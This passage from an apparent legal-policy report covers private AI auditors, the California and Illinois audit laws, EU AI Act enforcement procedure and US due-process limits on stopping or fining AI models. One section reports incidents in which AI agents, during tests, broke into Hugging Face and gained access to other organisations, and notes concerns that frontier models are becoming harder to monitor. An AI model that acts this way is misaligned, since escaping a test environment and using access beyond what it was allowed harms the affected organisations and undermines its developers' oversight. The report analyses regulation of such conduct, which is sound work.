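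Hadfield's scheme could be harder to defend in a federal law than the FINRA model, because the government would license the private regulators and check their results but wouldn't necessarily approve each requirement before a developer had to meet it. Ball's scheme is easier to defend against a developer's complaint, because developers would choose to join. Victims of misuse, however, would have no such choice, and they could no longer sue because a private body had issued a certificate. They would have a better argument than any developer, although legislatures have wide power to change tort law.

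States have more freedom to delegate regulatory work to private bodies because the Appointments Clause covers only federal officers. But due process, on which *Carter Coal* also relied, limits states too.

### What California and Illinois enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 originally resembled Ball's plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified. A later version would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits.

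The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must also decide when to revoke that status, for instance after a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court could therefore consider a good audit and still find the developer liable.

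AB 1405 covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. Under the final text, these auditors must register with the same agency from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not check their own work, or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the company, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. An audit report must list what the auditor couldn't examine, which should make it harder for a developer to withhold its test logs and still advertise a clean result. Before the agency removes an auditor from the register, it must explain why and let the auditor respond. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's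 standards.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could give a developer a favourable report and ask it for a job as soon as the audit ends.

Illinois is the only one of the three states with a frontier AI law that requires an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney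 General can enforce the law, and skipping the audit can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The law also requires conflict-of-interest screening, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Lawyers differ on how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's obligations under the Act in general. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower clause, which requires an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer had reported every incident.

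Illinois relies on private auditors to inspect developers but hasn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The auditor checks a developer against duties that the developer has partly written for itself. As with the EU's Code of Practice, a cautious company and a careless one could set very different limits, and both could pass their audits.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. Accountants know how to check whether a company followed its procedures, but few could tell whether a hacking test was any good. Many of the people with that expertise have worked for a developer.

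### Developers choosing their own referees

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks private certifiers would compete by being lenient. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing business. Weil adds that a legal shield would make matters worse, because a developer would do whatever earned the shield instead of looking for the cheapest ways to reduce risk.

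Letting developers choose their certifier can allow a model that should fail to pass, even if every certifier is honest. Suppose a careful evaluator would fail a model, but each certifier has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the certifiers' mistakes are independent, a developer that can try five of them has a 67% chance of finding one that passes the model. To prevent this, a law could require developers to disclose every certifier they approach and forbid them to switch while a safety question is open.

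There is good evidence that choosing and paying auditors differently can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

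The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking is also easier with pollution than with AI, because a second auditor can put another probe in the same chimney. Still, the experiment casts doubt on California's SB 813, which lets developers pay their auditors at market rates provided that the fee doesn't depend on the audit's outcome. The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report favourably even without a bonus, because they could hope to be hired again the following year.

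### What defenders of competition get right

Hadfield replies that a lax private regulator could lose its licence and with it all its customers. She doubts that private regulators would be easier to capture than public ones, whose budgets depend on politicians. Private regulators could also raise money from investors to develop better tests. Ball expects private bodies to understand developers better than a government agency would, and to try different methods side by side.

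The claim about expertise is fairly convincing. Private firms can offer salaries that the AI Office can't, and they can replace an outdated test in a week. Faster learning is less certain, because a firm that finds a better way to expose dangerous abilities has a commercial reason to keep it secret. California will require its designated organisations to send the agency and the legislature annual summaries of their methods, but the organisations can redact trade secrets and aren't required to show competitors anything. It would help if every licensed body had to tell the government and its competitors about the failures it found, such as a trick that got past a developer's safeguards.

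Hadfield also assumes that governments can judge private regulators by their results. That may work for frequent harms, like accidents involving self-driving cars, but it works badly for catastrophes. If one regulator's customers have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 2% chance, the careful regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years and the careless one has a 90% chance, so the government would probably see two clean records.

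The government could learn more by giving each private regulator 20 models in which officials had planted dangerous abilities, and seeing how many it caught. If one regulator caught 16 and another caught eight, the government would have a reason to suspend the second one's licence before anything went wrong. Preparing 20 flawed models takes fewer experts than examining every developer all year, so Weil's objection that a government expert enough to police private regulators hardly needs them is too strong. But the government would still need to hire some experts of its own.

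### Could insurers do better?

Weil proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to judge the risk accurately. It could hire the same experts as a certifier, charge more for a model that was hard to evaluate, and refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is now on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause fires.

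Insurance would probably make developers more careful about ordinary cyberattacks and fraud if courts held them liable for the harm. Insurers have priced new risks with little data before, including satellite launches. But they have much less reason to care about extreme disasters, because they can't lose more than the policy covers or more than they own.

Suppose an insurance policy covers $10 billion, and a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society. But the insurer would have no financial reason to cut the premium by more than about $10 million, so the developer would save money by doing without the safeguard.

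Weil accepts that insurance can't deal with the worst cases alone. He suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. He would also keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and make them liable for false ones. These are sensible additions, but they still require officials who can recognise a bad assessment.

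Insurance and independent audits can work together. An insurer would know the likely cost of a developer's ordinary accidents, while an auditor with no stake in the premium could examine the dangers the policy didn't cover. The developer shouldn't choose that auditor. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. The legislature could extend that fee to cover audits and have the agency assign an auditor to each developer before the first reports are due.

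## What procedure is owed before a regulator inspects, fines or stops a model?

An independent auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but only a public body can fine the developer or order it to stop. The more a decision could harm the developer, the more procedure the law generally requires first. Answering a list of questions takes some staff time, whereas losing a month's sales of a new model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

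The European Union has a detailed procedure for frontier models and began using it in August 2026. The United States has no federal frontier AI statute, so its procedural requirements come mostly from court cases about other subjects, including disability benefits, coal mining and horse racing.

### Questions and access to the model

Suppose the European Commission's AI Office hears that a model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It can start with an informal "structured dialogue" and then send the developer a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. According to Mondaq, the request must also warn the developer about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer gets no hearing first, which seems right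 for a step that burdens it so little.

If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must issue a decision specifying what access it wants and by when. It can ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets evaluators give the model tasks without seeing how it works inside. It can also ask for source code, model weights and anything else the developer's employees can use.

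The access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. Evaluators could repeat the hacking test through an API. If they suspected that the model had abilities ordinary testing didn't reveal, they might need the weights to retrain a copy and bring those abilities out. Nobody can undo a leak, so the Commission should explain why an API isn't enough before it asks for the weights.

The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions from these logs. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade group for technology companies, objected to this power when the Commission consulted on a draft in April. It argued that developers need logs to protect their models, and suggested controlled test environments instead.

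The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must first consider whether they share ownership, staff or resources with developers, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, presumably because so few people have the skills. CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave developers no formal way to object to an expert. Under the final text, developers may submit "reasoned observations" on an expert's suitability, but they cannot veto the appointment.

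A developer can challenge an access decision in the EU courts, but it normally has to comply in the meantime. American law may let it object earlier. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city law that made hotel owners show police their guest registers on demand. It held that an owner must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. The Court has a looser rule for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but frontier AI isn't yet among them. A federal AI statute should therefore let a developer take a disputed demand to a judge, and set a deadline of a few days so that the dispute doesn't outlast the test.

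### Corrections and fines in the European Union

After an evaluation, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request compliance measures, safeguards against a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The AI Act borrows some of its protections for developers from an older regulation on product safety checks (Springlex 2024, an online copy of the Act). Under Article 18 of that regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

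To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer broke its duties intentionally or negligently. It sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply may be up to 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Supporting evidence can go in annexes.

CCIA Europe reported that the draft had allowed only 14 days, and asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The final text partly meets this request, and the Commission can also extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons. The Commission should grant extensions readily in fine cases, since the conduct is usually over and a few more weeks harm nobody. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can ask for in EU competition cases. That is a weakness when a case depends on a disputed test, because engineers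 from both sides could probably settle some questions faster by talking than by exchanging documents.

The developer may see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings, when it gets every document mentioned in them, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the whole file without redactions, but they may not tell the developer what they learn. For example, the file might contain a rival's results on the same hacking test. An outside engineer could use them to argue that the Commission had treated the two companies differently, without the developer ever seeing how the rival's model worked. The internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel stay closed to everyone.

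If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must formally close the case. It can reopen the case later, for instance if the developer gave it misleading information.

A fine can be as high as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The €15 million ceiling therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million, or 3% of turnover. For one with a turnover of €40 million, it is €15 million, or 37.5%. The Commission must set the actual fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Even so, a fine near the ceiling would do far more harm to a small provider, which also has less money to spend on the 50 pages.

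The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time when the Commission's decision is before the EU courts doesn't count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

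### Can the Commission stop a model before the case begins?

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and prima facie evidence of a breach of the AI Act.

CCIA Europe wanted the clause deleted. It argued that the Act and the related product rules allow such orders only against AI systems, not against the models inside them, and that an implementing regulation can't add a power the Act doesn't contain. It also complained that the draft gave developers no right to be heard. The final text keeps the interim measures and still doesn't mention a hearing.

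The complaint about the hearing is the weaker one, because the Act gives developers the rights in Article 18 anyway. The urgency test in Article 5(3) also resembles Article 18's exception for urgent cases. A court would probably read the two together and require the Commission to hear the developer soon after the order. The Commission could have avoided the doubt by adding a sentence that requires this.

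The argument about missing powers is stronger. The Commission can reply that an interim order mostly changes the timing, because Article 93 already lets it request a model's withdrawal. But the developer can refuse that request and defend its refusal later, whereas an interim order binds it immediately.

Article 5(3) also has two practical defects. It sets no time limit on an interim order, whereas EU competition law requires the Commission to set one for interim orders made under it. Read literally, Article 5(3) also applies only before the Commission opens proceedings. If the Commission discovered an urgent danger a month after opening a case, it might have to rely on a request under Article 93 instead.

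### The first European cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of getting its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and 29 August was a Saturday.

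One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under other parts of the Act, companies don't have to answer "simple" requests about AI systems, but Mondaq warns that a model provider that ignores a request risks the full 3% fine.

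The AI Office then turned to the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's Claude had gained access to three other organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

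On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Uuk adds that it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

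Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admits that the Commission learned of some cases from the press and suggests that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, even an honest answer to a request for information may be incomplete, and the Commission may need access to logs and models sooner than the step-by-step procedure implies.

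KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission has not fined anyone, and its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

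That position is hard to reconcile with the duty itself. A developer has to assess the risk of an escape before running the test, but according to the official, the Act doesn't yet apply at that point. The Commission would have an easier case if it could show that the same model was already on sale in Europe, or that the developer failed to report the incident properly afterwards.

Timing is another possible defence. The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, but the incidents they disclosed in July 2026 took place before the Commission could fine anyone. EU law generally forbids penalties harsher than those in force at the time of the conduct. A fine would be easier to defend if it were for failures that continued into August 2026, or for a misleading answer to the Commission's questions.

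### When an American regulator can act first

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the leading case on what due process requires before the government takes away liberty or property. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical records and a questionnaire, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed after weighing (1) the private interest at stake, (2) the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and (3) the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

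The same test can apply to an order that delays a model for 30 days. Suppose the delay costs the developer $10 million a day, or $300 million in total, and a hearing before the order would cut the chance of a mistaken order from 20% to 10%. The hearing would save the developer $30 million on average. Suppose also that the hearing would take five days, during which the model would stay available and have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost to the public would be $10 million, so the hearing should come first. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $100 million, and the order should come first.

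Courts don't calculate like this, and nobody can currently tell those two risks apart. But the example shows the value of a quick hearing after an order. If the regulator hears the developer within five days and corrects its mistakes, a mistaken order costs $50 million instead of $300 million. A hearing before the order would then save only $5 million on average, which is less than the cost of waiting even at the lower risk.

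The Supreme Court has often let officials act in an emergency before holding a hearing. In 1908 it allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law under which federal inspectors must immediately halt surface coal mining that poses an imminent danger to the public. Under that law, a mining company that asks for temporary relief must get an answer within five days.

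A slow hearing can make an otherwise lawful order unconstitutional. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a stimulant in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but held the suspension unconstitutional because the law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. Officials also had up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. An order delaying an AI model for 30 days would have the same defect if the appeal took two months.

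In the hypothetical case, the regulator has a week before the launch to show the developer the test results and hear its reply, so it would struggle to justify acting without a hearing. It would have a much stronger reason to skip the hearing if an agent were already breaking into other companies' computers.

### When does a licence belong to its holder?

Due process applies only if the government takes away something the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor whose one-year contract was not renewed had no right to a hearing, because he hoped for another year but had no legal claim to one. Barchi did have a protected interest in his trainer's licence, because New York could suspend it only for a good reason.

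If Congress introduced licences for frontier AI, the wording of the statute would therefore affect who has a protected interest. If the agency could revoke a licence only after a safety violation, the developer would have a protected interest from the day it received the licence. A new applicant would have a weaker claim, especially if the agency could refuse a licence in the public interest. But if the agency had to grant a licence to anyone who passed certain tests, an applicant who passed them could argue that it was already entitled to one.

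The Administrative Procedure Act also usually requires an agency to tell a licence holder in writing what is wrong, and give it a chance to comply, before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency may skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

Congress should not try to avoid these duties by making licences revocable at will. Developers would hesitate to invest in a model that an official could withdraw without a reason, and a court might still find that an order interfered with the developer's property or its freedom to do business. Due process can protect even a company with no licence, as a 2026 ruling for Anthropic illustrates.

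### Which fines need a jury?

The European Commission investigates a developer, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine, and the EU courts can then review the decision. American federal agencies can't always impose fines this way. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, of misleading investors. One of its own judges heard the case, and the agency imposed a civil penalty of $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Jarkesy had a right to a jury trial in a federal court, because the penalty was a punishment and the claim closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud.

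The ruling left *Atlas Roofing* (1977) in place. In that case, the Court allowed a federal agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created new safety duties that ordinary courts had never enforced.

A fine for hiding three successful attacks from customers or investors would look a lot like *Jarkesy*, since the developer would have misled people about its product. A fine for filing an incident report a day late is closer to *Atlas Roofing*. Many cases would fall in between, such as when a developer gives the regulator misleading test results but never publishes them. A careful statute would let the agency impose small fines for late paperwork itself and require it to seek serious penalties in court. The jury right in *Jarkesy* binds only the federal government, so it doesn't stop New York's DIGIT from imposing its $1,000-a-day fines after its own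 hearing.

The right to a jury under *Jarkesy* covers penalties but generally not orders to stop doing something. The ruling could therefore lead an agency that wants to avoid a trial to delay a model when a fine would have been enough, even though the delay could cost the developer far more.

### Is a licence to release a model a restraint on speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are official bans on speech before anyone has heard or read it. Opponents of licensing can argue that requiring permission to release a model is a prior restraint, much like requiring a license to publish a book. They can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They can add that a model produces text for people to read and that its developer decides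 how it should answer.

If a court agreed, the regulator would need the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it. The Supreme Court struck down the system because it lacked three protections. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unlawful, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue. Any ban before the court rules must last only a short, fixed time. And the court must decide promptly.

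An open-ended licensing review would fail this test. A system that passed it might give the regulator seven days to clear the model or ask a judge to block it. If the regulator did neither, the developer could go ahead.

The main reply is that the government can regulate what software does even when the code is also speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found the ban was aimed at what the program could do. Model weights seem further from speech than that program, since nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access is arguably providing a service rather than publishing the model.

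This reply works well for a licence that depends on whether a model can break into networks. It works less well for biological weapons, where the danger may lie in the information the model gives people. It works worst for a rule against "harmful manipulation", which would require officials to judge what the model says. Developers who publish their weights have a better speech argument than those who only sell access.

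The safeguards in *Freedman* are worth including even if courts never require them. They add little work to a decision the regulator has already prepared. They also have a judge check the decision of an official whom, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss at will.

### A stop order that could survive a challenge

The law on surface mining is a better model for an emergency AI order than Article 5(3), because a mining order normally expires after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the mine. Similarly, a temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it.

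| | EU interim measure | US surface mining order | Proposed AI order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Urgent risk of serious damage | Imminent danger to the public or to the environment | A harm listed in the statute that could begin before a hearing |
| Evidence | An apparent breach of the AI Act | An inspector's finding | A documented test or incident, with written reasons |
| Hearing | Not mentioned, but probably required soon afterwards | Answer to a request for relief within five days | Within five days |
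| Duration | No stated limit | 30 days without a public hearing | Seven days, or 30 if a judge agrees |
| What ends it | A new decision or a court | Automatic expiry, relief or correction of the danger | Automatic expiry |

The trigger should be the threat of a harm that the statute names, rather than a breach as in Article 5(3), because a developer can follow every rule and still discover that its model is dangerous. The regulator should also have to consider milder steps, such as stopping new customers from signing up or ending one test run. These steps matter most for a model already in use, since hospitals and other businesses may depend on it.

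The statute should set one standard of proof for the facts and another for the risk. The regulator should show that the test or incident probably happened as the regulator describes. It shouldn't have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, because a 5% chance of disaster is a very good reason to wait a week.

The developer should receive the evidence within a day of the order. If the evidence includes dangerous details or a rival's secrets, the regulator could follow the EU's system and show those parts only to named outside lawyers and engineers. By the fifth day, an official who didn't issue the order should hear the developer's case. To keep the order in force beyond the seven days suggested earlier, the regulator should have to persuade a judge, who could extend it to a maximum of 30 days in total. Any longer restriction would need the ordinary procedure.

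The regulator also should not be able to issue a second order on the same evidence, since a series of seven-day orders could keep a model off the market all year without the regulator ever proving its case. A new test result or another incident should be enough to justify a new order.

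## How closely should courts examine technical judgments?

The judge who decides whether to extend a stop order will almost always know less about AI than the evaluators who tested the model. How much the judge should defer to them still depends on which part of the decision the developer disputes.

In the hypothetical case, a model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and the regulator wants to delay its release under a statute that requires "reasonable grounds" to fear a catastrophe. The developer could argue that breaking into one company's network isn't a catastrophe in the statute's sense, which is a question of law. It could argue that the evaluators misread a log and the model succeeded only twice, which is a question of fact. Or it could accept all three successes and argue that they are too weak a basis for a delay, which is a question of how to weigh an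 uncertain risk.

Since *Loper Bright*, American judges have answered questions of law for themselves. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) argues that they must determine what power the statute grants, and its limits, before they consider whether the agency used that power sensibly. Judges defer more to agencies on facts, and most of all on uncertain risks.

A regulator will therefore want to present a dispute as technical, and a developer will want to present it as legal. Suppose the statute covers models "capable of taking over a network". The judge decides whether that means a defended network, even though it sounds like a question for engineers. The question that does belong to the engineers is whether the simulated network resembles real ones.

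### Seat belts, nuclear waste and a railway

The main American test for an agency's reasoning comes from a dispute about seat belts. In 1977 the federal government required new cars to have either airbags or belts that fasten automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA said it could no longer predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and it dropped the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion.

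In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices faulted NHTSA for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The Court rejected the reasons the agency's supporters later offered in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, because judges may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

The majority also set out a general test, under which a rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

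The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those drivers were unusual and their cars wouldn't start until the belt was on. The majority left that judgment to the agency. But it thought NHTSA had overlooked that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it, so people who wear belts occasionally might end up wearing them regularly.

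The majority added that an agency can't "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'" to justify its decision. It must explain the evidence it has, and generally also why it acted before looking for more. Justice William Rehnquist, for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough. Pierce (2026) also quotes Rehnquist's view that a change of administration is a legitimate reason for an agency to look again at a rule's costs and benefits.

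Less than three weeks earlier, the same Court had been far more trusting in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. An appeals court rejected this because the commission had admitted the assumption was uncertain, but the justices reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

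An AI regulator's lawyers would surely quote that line, but O'Connor gave two other reasons for upholding the assumption. The commission had made it for a limited purpose, which didn't include choosing a burial site, and had offset the assumption's optimism by assuming elsewhere in its calculations that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. The commission had also disclosed what could go wrong, including water getting in after a meteor strike. Unlike NHTSA, which had treated uncertainty as a reason in itself, the commission described its uncertainty and explained why it was going ahead anyway.

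*Baltimore Gas* also shows a risk of deference, which in that case made it easier to license a hazardous technology. The commission found the evidence that a suitable repository site existed "tentative but favorable," yet more than forty years later the United States has no permanent repository for the spent fuel from its power plants. Judges who defer to an AI regulator will likewise sometimes uphold its decision to approve a model.

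The Supreme Court moved further towards deference in 2025, in a case about a proposed railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the lower court should have given "substantial" deference to the Surface Transportation Board's environmental study, and that the board didn't have to study the effects of separate projects at either end of the line. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, though three joined a separate opinion.

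Lawyers disagree about how much the *Seven County* decision changed the law. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that the Court "perhaps clarified, perhaps modified, or perhaps announced entirely new standards". The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* expresses hope for a clean division in which courts interpret statutes and agencies take the lead on science and policy. Glicksman (2025) seems less pleased in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, whose subtitle says that sweeping deference had become a "bedrock principle" "all of a sudden".

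*Seven County* probably helps an AI regulator less than it seems to. The environmental statute in that case only requires agencies to study and disclose the effects of their decisions, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh called it a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". A regulator could cite the ruling if a developer complained that the regulator's report on a model was too short. But *State Farm* is the closer precedent for an order that keeps a product off the market.

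### What counts as a manifest error?

When an EU institution has broad discretion over a complex question, EU judges cancel its decision only if it got the facts wrong, misused its powers or made a "manifest error of assessment". A manifest error is, roughly, a mistake so plain that the evidence can't reasonably support the conclusion.

In 1998 the EU banned several antibiotics from animal feed, fearing that bacteria in livestock would develop resistance and pass it to bacteria in humans. Its own scientific committee had not found an immediate danger from virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer. Pfizer challenged the ban in court, arguing among other things that the EU had assessed the risk badly and misapplied the precautionary principle, which lets officials act before the science is settled. The court rejected all the company's claims, according to the UN Environment Programme. The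 Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgments of the Court of First Instance* (2002), announced the ruling and the conditions for using the principle.

Under those conditions, officials must assess the risk as thoroughly as they can and may not act on conjecture. They may reject their scientists' advice, but only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. If the AI Office's scientific panel thought a hacking test was too artificial, the Commission could still act on the result, but it would have to give technical reasons for disagreeing with the panel.

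EU judges became stricter about evidence in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of carton packaging, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that the merged company would use its power over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. It also held that the Commission should have considered Tetra's promises about its future behaviour.

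The Court wanted especially good evidence because the predicted harm depended on a long chain of events. Predictions about AI misuse often depend on one too, since somebody must obtain the model, defeat its safeguards and find a victim. But the Commission had to show that the merger would probably harm competition, whereas a small chance of catastrophe can justify a short delay. An AI regulator should therefore need good evidence for each link in the chain, without having to show that the whole chain is likely.

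In *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated the test for evidence but warned lower courts not to take it too far. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures. Crédit lyonnais had to pass some of its customers' savings to a French public fund, and wanted to exclude the resulting claims on the fund from its total exposures. The ECB let it exclude only 66% of them. If customers suddenly withdrew their savings, the bank would have to pay them before it got the money back from the fund, and might have to sell other assets cheaply to do so.

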